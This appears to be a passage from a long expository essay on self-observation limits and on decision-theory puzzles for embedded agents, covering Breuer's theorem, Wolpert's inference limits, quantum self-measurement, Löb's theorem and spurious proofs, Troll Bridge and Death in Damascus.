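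The proof uses two assumptions. The first is consistency, which means that if s is in I({a}), then R(s) = a. An observer in state a can't infer that the whole is in a state where the observer isn't in a. The second is proper inclusion, which means that the observer is only part of the whole, in the sense that at least two different states of the whole, s and t, leave the observer in the same state c.

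Suppose the observer could distinguish s from t, using X and Y as above. Since s is in I(X), it is in I({a}) for some a in X, and by consistency a = R(s) = c, so c is in X. Similarly, t is in I({b}) for some b in Y, and b must also be c, so t is in I({c}). Since c is in X, everything in I({c}) is also in I(X), including t. This contradicts the choice of X, so the observer can't distinguish the two states.

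The smallest example is a world of two bits whose observer is the first bit. The world has four states (00, 01, 10 and 11), and the observer has two. The observer is 0 in both 00 and 01, so its state doesn't distinguish them. Adding a third bit to measure the other two doesn't help, because the world then has eight states and the observer has only four, even if it includes the new bit.

The argument makes no assumptions about how states change over time or what kind of thing a state is, so it applies to deterministic and random worlds, and to classical and quantum systems. *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) proves a related theorem from a generic model of physical interaction and applies it to systems that add a higher-level component to observe or control the rest.

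Breuer's theorem applies even when a measurement doesn't disturb the thing measured. In the two-bit world, the observer bit may leave the other bit completely undisturbed and still have too few states. People often attribute the limits of self-observation to disturbance, but *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016) suggests that classical physics allows one to make the disturbance as small as one likes, as when a very light pendulum measures a very heavy one coupled to it.

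Breuer's proof assumes that a physical theory can describe observation itself, so that what an observer finds out corresponds to a set of physical states. *The Measurement Problem Is the "Measurement" Problem* (2018) doubts this, arguing that an observer's account of an experience gets its meaning from the use of language and may not reduce to any state in the formalism. That may be a fair objection where human reports are concerned, but someone who wants to apply UDT or FDT to a physical agent can less easily raise it, because the agent's input then has to be some physical state.

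### What an observer can still learn

The theorem rules out distinguishing *all* present states, but an observer that knows something in advance about which states are possible can do much better. Suppose the observer in the two-bit world measures the other bit by flipping its own value if the other bit is 1.

| World before | World after | Observer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 0 |
| 01 | 11 | 1 |
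| 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 11 | 01 | 0 |

If the observer always starts at 0, only the top two rows can occur. Its final value then determines the entire state of the world, both before and after the measurement. Proper inclusion no longer holds for the states that can arise, so this does not conflict with the theorem. But if the observer could equally well have started at 1, a final value of 1 is compatible with both values of the other bit and gives the observer no information about it.

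An ordinary measuring instrument relies on the same kind of preparation, since someone has to set it to "ready" first. In *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) studied how such preparation affects what an observer can learn. They modeled observers and objects as collections of classical particles with positions and momenta. Each observer has a record, which may be its complete physical state or only part of it, such as its positions. Observers also differ in how much they initially know about the system they use to measure. If an observer's record is its complete physical state but its initial information is only partial, it can learn at most half of the object's variables. This limit resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, although the model is classical and deterministic.

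Observers in this model also face stricter limits when they predict than when they reconstruct the past. In one measurement that Gonda and colleagues illustrate, the observer can infer from its final position where the object was beforehand and what momentum it has now, but not where it is now. If a measurement must also give the same result when repeated, even an observer whose record is its complete state cannot learn some things about the object. These limits concern learning about an outside object, so they are in addition to Breuer's.

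Breuer's consistency condition compares the observer's state with the state of the whole *at the same time*, so his proof doesn't apply to records of the past. For example, a diary can describe yesterday in full without describing the ink of today's entry. But as the table shows, an observer that doesn't know how it started can't reconstruct the past either.

A program can even contain its own complete source code. At first sight this seems impossible, since the code would have to contain a copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on. The trick is to use one piece of text twice, as in this instruction:

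Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

An instruction can make whoever follows it print that same instruction. Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets FDT refer to its own procedure, generalizes this. As *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) states it, for any computable function f that turns programs into programs, some program e behaves exactly like f(e). If f(x) is a program that prints x, then e prints its own text. If f(x) instead does some other calculation with x, then e does that calculation with its own code. The program doesn't need to store a second copy of itself. In a construction from *The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and minimal shifts of finite type* (2018), a simulated machine moves its reading head to where its own program is written and reads the bits it needs.

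None of this conflicts with Breuer's theorem, because source code isn't a present state. A computer running a single program passes through a vast number of states, which differ in the step it has reached and the contents of its memory. An agent's knowledge of its own code also depends on a guarantee that the hardware runs that code. If a stray particle flips a bit in the circuits that execute the code, the stored text may stay the same but no longer describe what the hardware does. For FDT and UDT, though, code is more useful to know than the present state, since both theories evaluate the outputs of a procedure, and the procedure stays the same from one state to the next.

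### One question that no device can answer

More memory lets an observer distinguish more states, even if never all of them. David Wolpert found a limit that applies however much memory the observer has. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert 2007) describes observation, prediction and memory in the same way. It defines a device as a pair of functions, X and Y, on the set of all possible histories of the universe. X is how someone sets the device up, including the question put to it, and Y is its answer, yes or no. The device infers a quantity Γ if, for each value Γ can take, some set-up guarantees a correct answer to "Does Γ have this value?"

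Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives an example with only three possible histories.

| History | Set-up X | Answer Y | Quantity Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | 1 |
| b | 2 | no | 1 |
| c | 1 | no | 2 |

In set-up 1, the device correctly answers "Is Γ equal to 1?" with yes in history a and no in history c. In set-up 2, it correctly answers "Is Γ equal to 2?" with no, because that set-up occurs only in history b, where Γ is 1. So the device infers Γ. The definition is generous, as Wolpert acknowledges, because a device counts as inferring a quantity even if its answers are right by accident, and this makes the impossibility results stronger.

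The simplest of these results is that every device fails to infer something. If a device is asked "Is your answer to this question no?", it can be correct only by answering yes exactly when it answers no. The same question can be disguised as a forecast. The laws of physics determine the set of states the universe could be in at noon if the device answers yes at 11 a.m. At 10 a.m., the device is asked whether the universe will be outside that set at noon. The device can't be guaranteed to answer correctly, even if the universe is finite and deterministic, the device has unlimited computing power, and the correct answer is written into its instructions.

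A second device may be able to answer a question that the first can't. But if every set-up of one device is compatible with every set-up of the other, at most one of them can infer the other. Suppose Bob has to say whether Alice's answer is yes, while Alice has to say whether Bob's answer is no. Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right.

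These results don't rule out answering most questions. For any particular quantity, there is a possible device that infers it, and few people need a weather computer to predict its own output. An agent's own next choice is a more difficult case, because the agent can use a prediction of that choice when making it.

### Correlations between the observer and the world

In quantum mechanics, Breuer's theorem has a consequence with no classical counterpart. Consider a spin and a pointer that has just measured it, and compare these two states of the pair:

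|plus⟩ = (|up⟩|pointer "up"⟩ + |down⟩|pointer "down"⟩)/√2

|minus⟩ = (|up⟩|pointer "up"⟩ − |down⟩|pointer "down"⟩)/√2

Physicists describe part of an entangled system by its reduced state, which gives the right probabilities for every measurement on that part alone. In both states above, the pointer has the same reduced state, with equal weights for "up" and "down", so no measurement on the pointer alone can distinguish plus from minus. Someone outside can tell them apart every time with a measurement on the pair whose possible results include "plus" and "minus".

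The plus and minus states differ only in how the pointer and the spin are correlated. Breuer's corollary is that an observer can't measure all the quantum correlations between itself and an outside system. Jennings (2020) puts this differently in *Modified Relational Quantum Mechanics*, saying that neither entangled party can measure the phases between the terms, such as the plus or minus sign. Jennings adds that the argument doesn't apply unmodified to de Broglie-Bohm theory, which isn't based on quantum amplitudes alone.

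If someone tosses a coin to decide whether to prepare the pointer's spin as up or down, the pointer has the same reduced state. Over many runs, an outside experimenter can tell this mixture from the superposition, because the test for plus succeeds every time on |plus⟩ but only half the time on the mixture. An observer inside, who has access only to the pointer's state, can't tell them apart and may consistently mistake one for the other. Breuer called this "subjective decoherence". In ordinary decoherence, a system's interactions with its surroundings spread the correlations so widely that outside experimenters can no longer detect the superposition in practice. Subjective decoherence requires no surroundings and affects only the observer inside.

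The theorem doesn't establish that subjective decoherence explains why observers see a single result, because an observer who can't tell a superposition from a coin toss might still be in the superposition. Jennings reaches this conclusion only by adding that the entangled observer finds itself in only one of the possible states, and calls this part of the discussion heuristic.

### Do single events escape the theorem?

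So far, the comparison between the superposition and the coin toss has been statistical. In a single run with the coin toss, the pointer is in the state "up" or "down". For a single run with the superposition, Breuer took the pointer's state to be its reduced state, which is neither of these. The theorem applies only when the observer's state is the same in both cases, and here it isn't. According to *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008), Breuer concluded that an observer can tell a superposition from a mixture in individual events, and therefore can't see a collapse.

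This is hard to reconcile with subjective decoherence. If single events differed detectably, a long series of them would too, whatever their averages. Although the two kinds of ensemble have the same statistical state, *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* therefore rejects Breuer's claim that an observer can't distinguish them.

Mayburov (2012), in *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements*, argues instead that single events don't escape. Let Ψ₁ be the final state of the whole when the spin was up, and Ψ₂ the final state when it was down. To notice a superposition in a single run, the observer would need some quantity G with definite values g₁ in Ψ₁ and g₂ in Ψ₂, and a different definite value g₀ in aΨ₁ + bΨ₂. But measurable quantities act linearly in quantum mechanics, so

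G(aΨ₁ + bΨ₂) = ag₁Ψ₁ + bg₂Ψ₂

and this equals g₀(aΨ₁ + bΨ₂) only if g₁ and g₂ are both equal to g₀. No such quantity exists, even among those that belong to the whole system. Mayburov infers that the observer must register either "up" or "down", at random, with the probabilities that the Born rule gives.

The algebra is correct and makes Breuer's position on single events hard to maintain. The inference to a random result is weaker. Mayburov assumes that a result such as "undefined" can't occur and that the observer always registers one of the two familiar results, which the measurement problem leaves in doubt. Mayburov also derives the probabilities by matching the average to the reduced state, but reading the weights in a reduced state as probabilities already relies on the Born rule.

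### Albert's automaton

David Albert described a quantum automaton that seems to know more about itself than any outsider could. It has a first memory register that measures a spin, which leaves the spin and the register in the state |plus⟩. The automaton then uses a second register to test whether this pair is in the plus state. The test is certain to succeed, and it doesn't disturb the pair, so the result is

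|plus⟩|second register "plus"⟩

Suppose the automaton found the spin to be up. It can now predict that measuring the spin again will give "up" and that testing the pair again will give "plus". These two quantities are incompatible. If the spin is certainly up and the first register certainly reads "up", the pair passes the plus test only half the time. An outside physicist who describes the pair as |plus⟩ can predict the test but not the spin.

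This is consistent with Breuer's theorem. Although both registers belong to one automaton, the second is not part of the pair it tests, and it records a correlation that only the first was unable to measure.

Monton (1998) replied in *Quantum-Mechanical Self-Measurement* that people have drawn the wrong conclusion from such cases. He argued that we can predict and measure the values of two incompatible quantities, but we can't know both values at once.

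The registers themselves give one reason to agree. To use the two results together, some third part of the automaton must read the first register. The spin, the first register and this third part are then in the state

(|up⟩|"up"⟩|"up"⟩ + |down⟩|"down"⟩|"down"⟩)/√2

Once the automaton consults its record of the spin, another test of the original pair would give "plus" only half the time, although the second register still reads "plus". Pressing one button after "up" and another after "down" has the same effect, because the finger's position is then a copy of the result. The automaton can hold both records, but it can't act on its result for the spin and still rely on its prediction about the pair.

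### What a policy can depend on

The consequence for decision theory is simple in the classical case. If the agent's state is R(s) when the world is in state s, then an agent that follows the policy π does π(R(s)). Two states of the world that leave the agent in the same state lead to the same act. UDT still recommends the policy π that maximizes

Σ P(s) · U(s, π)

where the sum runs over the possible states s, P(s) is the prior probability of s, and U(s, π) is the utility of how things go in s if the agent follows π. But the only policies available are those that take R(s) as their input.

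For example, suppose an agent can't tell which of two equally likely states the world is in, and someone offers it $10 for naming the right one. "Name the right one" isn't a policy, because it requires different responses to the same input. Every available policy earns $5 on average. If an outsider who can tell the states apart offers to reveal the answer for $2, the agent should buy it, because the message would be a new input and would raise the agent's average earnings to $8 after the fee.

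This limit restricts the inputs a policy can use, but it is not a problem for UDT or FDT. Both theories allow for many worlds in which the agent receives the same input, and neither requires the agent to know its complete present state. They do require a good enough model of the world, and fitting that model inside the agent is a further difficulty, especially if the agent keeps learning.

Breuer's theorem isn't a reason to prefer either theory, though. A causal decision theorist facing the same offer would also buy the answer for $2. As with the urn, whether the agent updates makes no difference here. The theories can still disagree in cases like counterfactual mugging, but not because there are states the agent can't distinguish.

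A table of inputs and acts leaves out the physical process by which Albert's automaton acts on a record. That process can change what happens next, so a policy of ignoring the spin result may have different consequences from a policy of using it, even if the automaton presses the same button. UDT can account for this because U depends on the whole policy, not just on the resulting act. But whoever specifies U has to model the agent's reading of its own memory as part of the physics.

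The main difficulty is that R(s) may not be an input the policy covers. In a classical world, R(s) is always a definite state of the agent, which one can look up in the policy. But in the state |plus⟩, the pointer's reduced state is neither "up" nor "down", so a policy with entries for only those two has no entry for it. If Mayburov is right, the pointer is in one of those two states at random, and the sum has to run over results as well as states. If the reduced state completely describes the pointer, one needs another account of when the agent has received the input "up", and the friend in the sealed laboratory needs that account before predicting anything.

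## What happens when an agent works out its own choice in advance?

An agent can have trouble predicting itself even if there is no doubt about what it has observed. Suppose a computer program has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It cares only about money and knows its own source code, so it can work out that it is going to take the $10. To compare its options as an evidential decision theorist does, it also needs the probability of ending up with $5 given that it takes the $5. By the usual definition this is

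P(gets $5 | takes $5) = P(gets $5 and takes $5) / P(takes $5) = 0/0

which is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant point out that ordinary probability theory forces this on any agent that knows its own code. The theory gives every logical truth a probability of one, and what a given program does with a given input is a logical truth. An agent that is ignorant of most logical truths could still discover this one.

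Mathematicians can avoid the fraction by taking conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios. Frank Ramsey, an early theorist of subjective probability, favored this approach, as Liu and Price note in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019). The agent could then be certain that it won't take the $5 and still have definite expectations about taking it.

Those expectations might still be silly, and adding some uncertainty doesn't help much. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would also be insane and things would go badly for it in other ways. All its conditional probabilities are well defined, and an agent relying on them would avoid the right-hand path. But if it always goes left for this reason, it has never considered what lies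 to the right.

### Predicting while deciding

Philosophers were arguing about self-prediction long before anyone proposed FDT. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that someone choosing between options can't be certain which one she will take. The strong thesis, which Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defended, is that she can't assign any probabilities to those options.

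In Levi's argument, an agent prefers the $10 to the $5, and someone offers her a bet that pays $100 if she takes the $10. She can accept the bet and then take the $10, so the bet is worth buying at any price up to $100. If the price she would pay measures her probability of taking the $10, she must be certain that she will take it. But by the weak thesis, an act she is certain she won't perform isn't one of her options. Taking the $10 is then her only option, so requiring her to choose the best option rules nothing out. Levi concludes that she shouldn't assign probabilities to her options while she is deliberating.

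Rabinowicz replies that willingness to do two things together doesn't imply willingness to do either one alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but she won't accelerate if she doubts whether she will swerve. Similarly, someone who isn't sure she will take the $10 shouldn't pay the full $100 for the bet. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that this changes the example, because buying the bet and taking the $10 is assumed to be a single option she controls.

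Rabinowicz makes a better objection: the bet disturbs what it is supposed to measure, because offering it gives her a new reason to take the $10. A thermometer that heated the soup would also give a bad reading, but the soup would still have a temperature. He also asks what happens to a prediction she made yesterday on good evidence. She still has that evidence today and learns nothing new merely by starting to deliberate, so it is hard to see why she should give the prediction up.

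Spohn argues more simply that such probabilities are no use in making a decision. Levi comes close to relying on the same argument. In his 2007 reply, he accepts that someone could assign probabilities to her options without contradicting herself, but calls those probabilities a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) suggests many possible uses for them.

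Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, agrees that an agent's beliefs about what she will do can't help to justify an act, but thinks they are needed to explain how her decision brings the act about. For Joyce, a deliberating agent grows more confident that she will decide on an option as it looks better to her. Because this confidence helps to make itself true, it isn't wishful thinking, and she may ignore earlier evidence about what she is likely to do.

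Liu and Price think that most of the disagreement is about words. Ramsey would call an intention what Joyce calls a belief about one's own decision, and Joyce and Ramsey agree that it doesn't have to follow the prior evidence. To show that the label matters little, Liu and Price imagine someone whose phone assistant predicts her choices from her restaurant bookings and shopping history. They think we can choose whether to count the phone's probabilities as hers.

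FDT and UDT could still work if the strong thesis is true, since neither needs an unconditional probability for the agent's own act. Joyce's permission to ignore evidence is harder to extend to every agent. A person can disregard statistics about what people like her usually do, but a program that accepts whatever it can prove can't disregard a proof about its own output unless someone has designed it to.

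### Five dollars or ten

The five-and-ten problem shows how damaging such a proof can be. It consists of two short programs that can refer to each other's code. U, the world, returns the amount of money the agent gets. A, the agent, returns the bill it takes.

**U:** If A() = 10, return 10. If A() = 5, return 5.

Agent A spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise, it returns 10.

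If the search is long enough, it always succeeds, and the agent takes the $5 instead of the $10. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Take a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and write □P for "P is provable in this system". Löb's theorem is that if the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. In symbols,

□(□P → P) → □P

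An article in Inference explains why this is surprising. If the axioms are sound, everything provable is true, so "if P is provable, then P is true" holds for every sentence P. Yet the system can prove this statement only when it can also prove P.

The proof uses a sentence Q that is equivalent to "if Q is provable, then P is true". Suppose Q is provable. Then "if Q is provable, then P is true" is provable too, and so is "Q is provable", since the system can check its own proofs. Together these prove P, and by the theorem's starting assumption P is then true. So if Q is provable, P is true. This is equivalent to Q, so we have proved Q. Therefore Q is provable, and P follows.

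For the agent, let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". Demski and Garrabrant's argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose P is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof.
2. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent returns 5.
3. The world then returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent doesn't return 10. In formal logic, an "if" statement with a false first part is true whatever comes after it, so the second half of P is true as well.
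5. So if P is provable, P is true. This follows from the code of the two programs, and the agent's own formal system can prove it.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Löb's theorem places no limit on the length of proofs, but real agents have limited time. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version for reasoners with limited memory and speed.

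The agent's reasoning is logically valid. "If I take the $10, I get nothing" is true in the logician's sense because the agent doesn't take the $10. Its mistake is to treat such a sentence as information about what would happen if it took the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call the result a spurious proof. More thought doesn't help, because the agent finds the proof by searching longer.

The agent's design is slightly unfair, because it takes the $10 only by default. Suppose instead that it searches for a proof of what both acts would yield, starting with the shortest, and takes the better act according to the first proof it finds. In this simple world it will take the $10, since the correct values are very easy to prove. But if someone replaces the world program with a convoluted one that provably gives the same results, the shortest proof may be a spurious one that doesn't require working through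 the convoluted code.

Having the agent check proofs from elsewhere doesn't help either. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that accepts a recommendation only if it comes with a valid proof. A malicious assistant can still mislead this agent with a spurious proof, because that proof is valid. According to the post, Benja Fallenstein was the first to notice that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT.

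People seem to be immune to this problem. If asked what would happen if they took the $5, they might say something absurd, such as that they would have to be blind, but this does no harm because they still take the $10. The program's equally absurd belief is about the better option, so it never takes that option and never tests the belief.

The five-and-ten problem has no predictor, copies or observations, so the error doesn't depend on whether the agent updates. Any agent can make it if the agent can prove what it will do and judges each option by what logically follows from choosing it.

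### Keeping the agent from knowing

One repair, known as "playing chicken with the universe", makes it impossible for the agent to prove what it will do. Vladimir Nesov proposed that before comparing its options, the agent should look for a proof that it *won't* take some act. If it finds one, it immediately takes that act.

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* shows how this works in Newcomb's problem. The halting oracle is an imaginary device that reports whether a given program ever stops, which lets the agent find out whether a proof exists. From the world's code alone, the agent can prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. If it could also prove, spuriously, that taking one box yields $42, the two amounts would conflict, so it could prove that it doesn't take one box. It would then take one box at once, and so would have proved a falsehood from its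 axioms. If the axioms are sound, then, no such proof exists, and the agent takes one box because it has proved that doing so yields more.

An agent like this resembles the person in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) who does the opposite of any prediction he is shown, including his own. However much anyone knows about him, they can't show him a correct prediction. In the five-and-ten problem, not knowing its choice in advance does the agent no harm. But the agent can't prove that its own axioms are sound, so it can't rule out taking an action for the strange reason that it has proved it won't take it.

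Another repair is to have the agent explore by occasionally trying each act at random and learning from the results. This works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. Otherwise, it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its normal choices. One way to prevent such predictions is to have the agent do something else whenever it is too sure of what it will do, which is close to playing chicken.

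Demski and Garrabrant give an example in which exploration misleads an agent that deals with predictors. Someone who explores by sometimes acting at random applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the applicant's source code, and wants a guard who wouldn't steal even if sure of getting away with it. The interviewer may not foresee a random theft, or may excuse it as a one-off, and so hires the applicant. The guard then steals at random and learns from experience that stealing is profitable, even though the interviewer would not have hired someone who stole habitually.

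An agent that follows FDT can evaluate an action without experimenting or being uncertain about what it will choose. It sets the output of its decision procedure to "take the $10" in a graph, follows the arrows, and finds that it gets $10. It can do this even when it is certain that it will take the $5, because setting a variable doesn't require dividing by the variable's probability or proving anything from its value.

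This works only if someone has supplied the right graph. Demski and Garrabrant observe that when we describe a decision problem and then try out different agents in it, we have already divided the world into an agent and everything else, which they call "most of the work". The agent can't make this division by watching what happens, since it only sees the results of the output it gives. *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems* points out that an agent following UDT always takes one box in Newcomb's problem, so if the agent knows this, only one choice is consistent with the description of the problem. An outside observer can compare agents that make different choices without any inconsistency.

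### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, tests whether an agent with sensible probabilities can manage without a graph. The agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a stupid reason. A safe crossing is worth 10, an explosion −10, and staying off the bridge 0.

In the first version, the agent acts only on what it can prove, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and its axioms are inconsistent. A consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that requires proof understandably stays off the bridge. Oddly, though, the agent becomes certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, when it should be unsure.

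The version with probabilities is worse. The agent gives probability one to everything it can prove. It crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing, and stays if it assigns probability zero to staying. These two clauses, which amount to playing chicken, prevent division by zero. Otherwise, the agent chooses the act with the higher expected utility, and stays if there is a tie. If the agent crosses because of the first clause, the troll blows up the bridge. Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

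1. Suppose X is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. Since X is provable, the agent expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. So it didn't cross because crossing looked better.
3. It must have crossed because it had given crossing probability zero. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
4. So if X is provable, X is true. The agent can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it can prove X.

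The agent is now certain that crossing would cause an explosion, so it stays. The size of the loss makes no difference. The agent would refuse to cross even if an explosion reduced its payoff by only 0.000001, in which case crossing would be a good bet unless the chance of an explosion was above 99.99999%.

Readers of the post have defended the agent by pointing out that an outsider who knew its code and saw it start to cross would be right to expect an explosion, because an agent like this crosses only if its reasoning has gone wrong. But the agent is deciding whether to cross, and it reasons as though crossing could make its logic faulty. Demski compares it to an evidential theorist who refuses to smoke in a case like Fred's.

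Exploration doesn't help the agent if the troll also regards a random crossing as stupid. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing on a particular day yields −10. Then it will cross that day only at random or through the chicken clause, and the troll will blow up the bridge in both cases, so Löb's theorem applies as before. Demski argues that even an agent using logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that the agent hasn't yet proved or refuted, would eventually find the proof and never cross again. Before then, it might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time.

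This last result is disputed. *passing troll bridge* calls the argument for it "rather sketchy" and reports that some agents of this type might cross the bridge. The proof assumes that the agent's beliefs match what it has proved as soon as it has proved it, so an agent whose beliefs follow its proofs more loosely can avoid the result. This solution is uncomfortable because following proofs more closely normally improves an agent's beliefs, but here it would make the agent's decisions worse.

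An agent that learns only by trial and error, without reasoning logically about itself, can also fail to cross. If the troll punishes every trial, the agent may conclude that the bridge is dangerous. But if it starts out optimistic enough, it crosses and keeps crossing. Optimism doesn't help the agent in the probabilistic version. However confident that agent is in its own logic, it becomes certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed.

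### Death in Damascus

An agent's prediction of its own choice can also upset that choice, even when the prediction is well defined and accurate. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares add dollar amounts to an old example. Death knocks on your door in Damascus and says he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. You value your life at $1,000 and will die if you and Death are in the same city tomorrow. Death chose his city yesterday by predicting yours, and he is never wrong.

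A causal decision theorist treats Death's location as fixed. Let p be her probability that he will be in Damascus. Staying is then worth $1,000 × (1 − p), and fleeing is worth $1,000 × p − $1. If she is 90% confident that she will stay, p is 0.9, so staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899, which inclines her to flee. But the more she expects to flee, the more likely she thinks it is that Death will be in Aleppo, which makes staying look better. Rabinowicz cites this kind of instability as a reason to think that people do have probabilities for their own options, because the instability is hard to describe without them.

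According to Joyce, the agent should keep revising her probabilities until staying and going to Aleppo are worth the same to her. This happens when she is 50.05% confident of staying, and Joyce then permits either choice. She dies whichever city she chooses, and if she goes to Aleppo she also wastes a dollar.

In FDT, Death's prediction depends on the output of her decision procedure, so setting that output to "flee" puts Death in Aleppo, and setting it to "stay" puts him in Damascus. Staying is worth $0 and fleeing −$1, so she stays. Knowing in advance that she will stay doesn't change these values, so her decision is stable even if she predicts it perfectly.

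The theories disagree about more than a dollar in a second case, where fleeing is free and you can pay $1 for a truly random coin whose fall Death can't predict. If you buy the coin and let it decide where you go, you have a 50% chance of survival. Otherwise you are sure to die. On the standard versions of causal decision theory, the coin is worth $499 and at least one of the other options is worth $500 or more, so you shouldn't buy it. Under FDT, the coin is also worth $499 but the other options are worth nothing, so you should buy it. Levinstein and Soares doubt that even committed causal theorists would refuse the coin. Evidential theorists would also buy it, and would stay in Damascus in the original case, so these examples count against causal decision theory more than they support FDT in particular.

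It matters that Death doesn't say where he is going, because he couldn't accurately name a city if you would always go to the other one. If several announcements would come true once you heard them, he can steer you by choosing among them. Demski and Garrabrant note that you still choose your pattern of responses, and can choose it to your own advantage. A pattern of responses to possible announcements is a policy, so UDT is well suited to this problem. The same applies when the announcement comes from the agent's own attempt to predict itself, as long as it can work out what each pattern of responses would lead to.

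### Which facts change with the choice?

To work this out, an agent must know what to hold fixed when it supposes that its procedure gives a different output. In Death in Damascus, FDT gets its answer by letting Death's calculation change along with the output. On Troll Bridge, the agent seems to go wrong by letting the consistency of its logic change along with its act. If it held that consistency fixed, it could weigh a small risk of an explosion against a likely gain of 10, and cross. But the result of Death's calculation and the consistency of a set of axioms are both mathematical facts. An account of logical counterfactuals has to explain why the first should change and the second should stay fixed, and no agreed account does. Levinstein and Soares admit this, and add that FDT lacks a theory of when two different algorithms are similar enough for their outputs to change together, which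 it needs if Death's model of the agent is only approximate.

This gap is a special problem for FDT and UDT. Division by zero is a problem for evidential theorists and for followers of UDT who evaluate outputs by conditioning, as Dai prefers. Spurious proofs are a problem for anyone who infers an act's consequences from what it logically implies, including followers of proof-based versions of UDT. Causal theorists avoid both problems by surgery on a graph, as FDT does, but they only have to imagine a body moving differently. This is also hard to reconcile with complete self-knowledge, though it doesn't require imagining that mathematics is different in the predictor's head.

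Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that most people can use FDT without imagining anything impossible. They don't know what function their decision procedure computes, so they can suppose, as Schwarz suggested, that they are the kind of agent who takes one box. An agent has to suppose something impossible only if it is certain which function it computes and certain that it would still compute that function if the recommendation were different. Kocurek thinks this is rarely true of humans but may be true of artificial agents with access to their own source code. If so, an agent's need for a theory of logical counterfactuals grows as it learns more about itself.

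Kocurek also thinks that the problem can be solved, and that philosophers already have several candidate theories. Some add impossible worlds to the possible ones and rank them by how similar they are to ours. Others put mathematical facts into causal graphs, much as FDT does. Kocurek's own approach treats an impossible supposition as a change in what the words mean. Supposing that a contradiction is true means considering an interpretation of "not" or "and" on which the sentence comes out true. This answers Schwarz's worry that the probabilities would stop making sense. The agent can give both a sentence and its negation probability one under its reinterpreted "not". The theorist describing the agent uses "not" in the ordinary way, and on that reading the probabilities still add up.

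That makes the calculation coherent, but the agent still has to choose from a vast number of interpretations. Kocurek suspects that no single ranking or graph is right for every case, and suggests that artificial agents might learn which ones bring the best results in typical situations. An engineer could learn this by putting many different agents through the same problem. An agent inside the problem that learns from experience faces the same difficulty as the security guard, who discovers what happens after an unpredictable theft and mistakes it for what would happen to a thief.

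## What should an agent predict when it is inside the system being measured?

Sometimes an agent has to predict what somebody else will find by measuring it. Wigner's friend is in this position. Suppose the spin she measures is equally likely to come out up or down. If her laboratory evolves unitarily, Wigner should describe it by the earlier state |plus⟩, with her memory in the pointer's place:

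|plus⟩ = (|up⟩|saw "up"⟩ + |down⟩|saw "down"⟩)/√2

Wigner considered only the simplest measurement, asking the friend what she had seen. *Respecting One's Fellow* (DeBrota, Fuchs and Schack, 2020) recounts that he found the superposition absurd because it implied that she was in "suspended animation" until she answered. He concluded that the linear equations of quantum mechanics must fail for conscious beings. But asking her can't test this conclusion, since she would answer "up" half the time whether the laboratory was in the superposition or in one of its two terms. David Deutsch later considered measurements that could distinguish these cases, because their results depend on both terms being present.

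### Predictions the friend can check

Baumann and Brukner (2019), in *Wigner's friend as a rational agent*, use a measurement of this kind to test the friend's own predictions. Their protocol has three steps:

1. The friend measures the spin and sees "up" or "down".
2. She writes down how likely Wigner is to get the result "+" when he tests whether the spin and her memory together are in the state |plus⟩. She passes this note out of the laboratory.
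3. Wigner makes the measurement and writes the result on a second sheet of paper.

If she saw "up" and applies the collapse rule, she describes the laboratory as |up⟩|saw "up"⟩, and the Born rule gives "+" a probability of (1/√2)² = 1/2. If she saw "down", the probability is also 1/2. But if the laboratory has evolved unitarily, it is in the state |plus⟩ and Wigner is certain to get "+".

Because the friend writes "1/2" whichever result she saw, her note carries no information about the result, and passing it out leaves the superposition intact. If the spin's chances were 36% and 64% instead, she would give "+" a probability of 36% after seeing "up" and 64% after seeing "down", so the note would reveal her result and passing it out would destroy the superposition.

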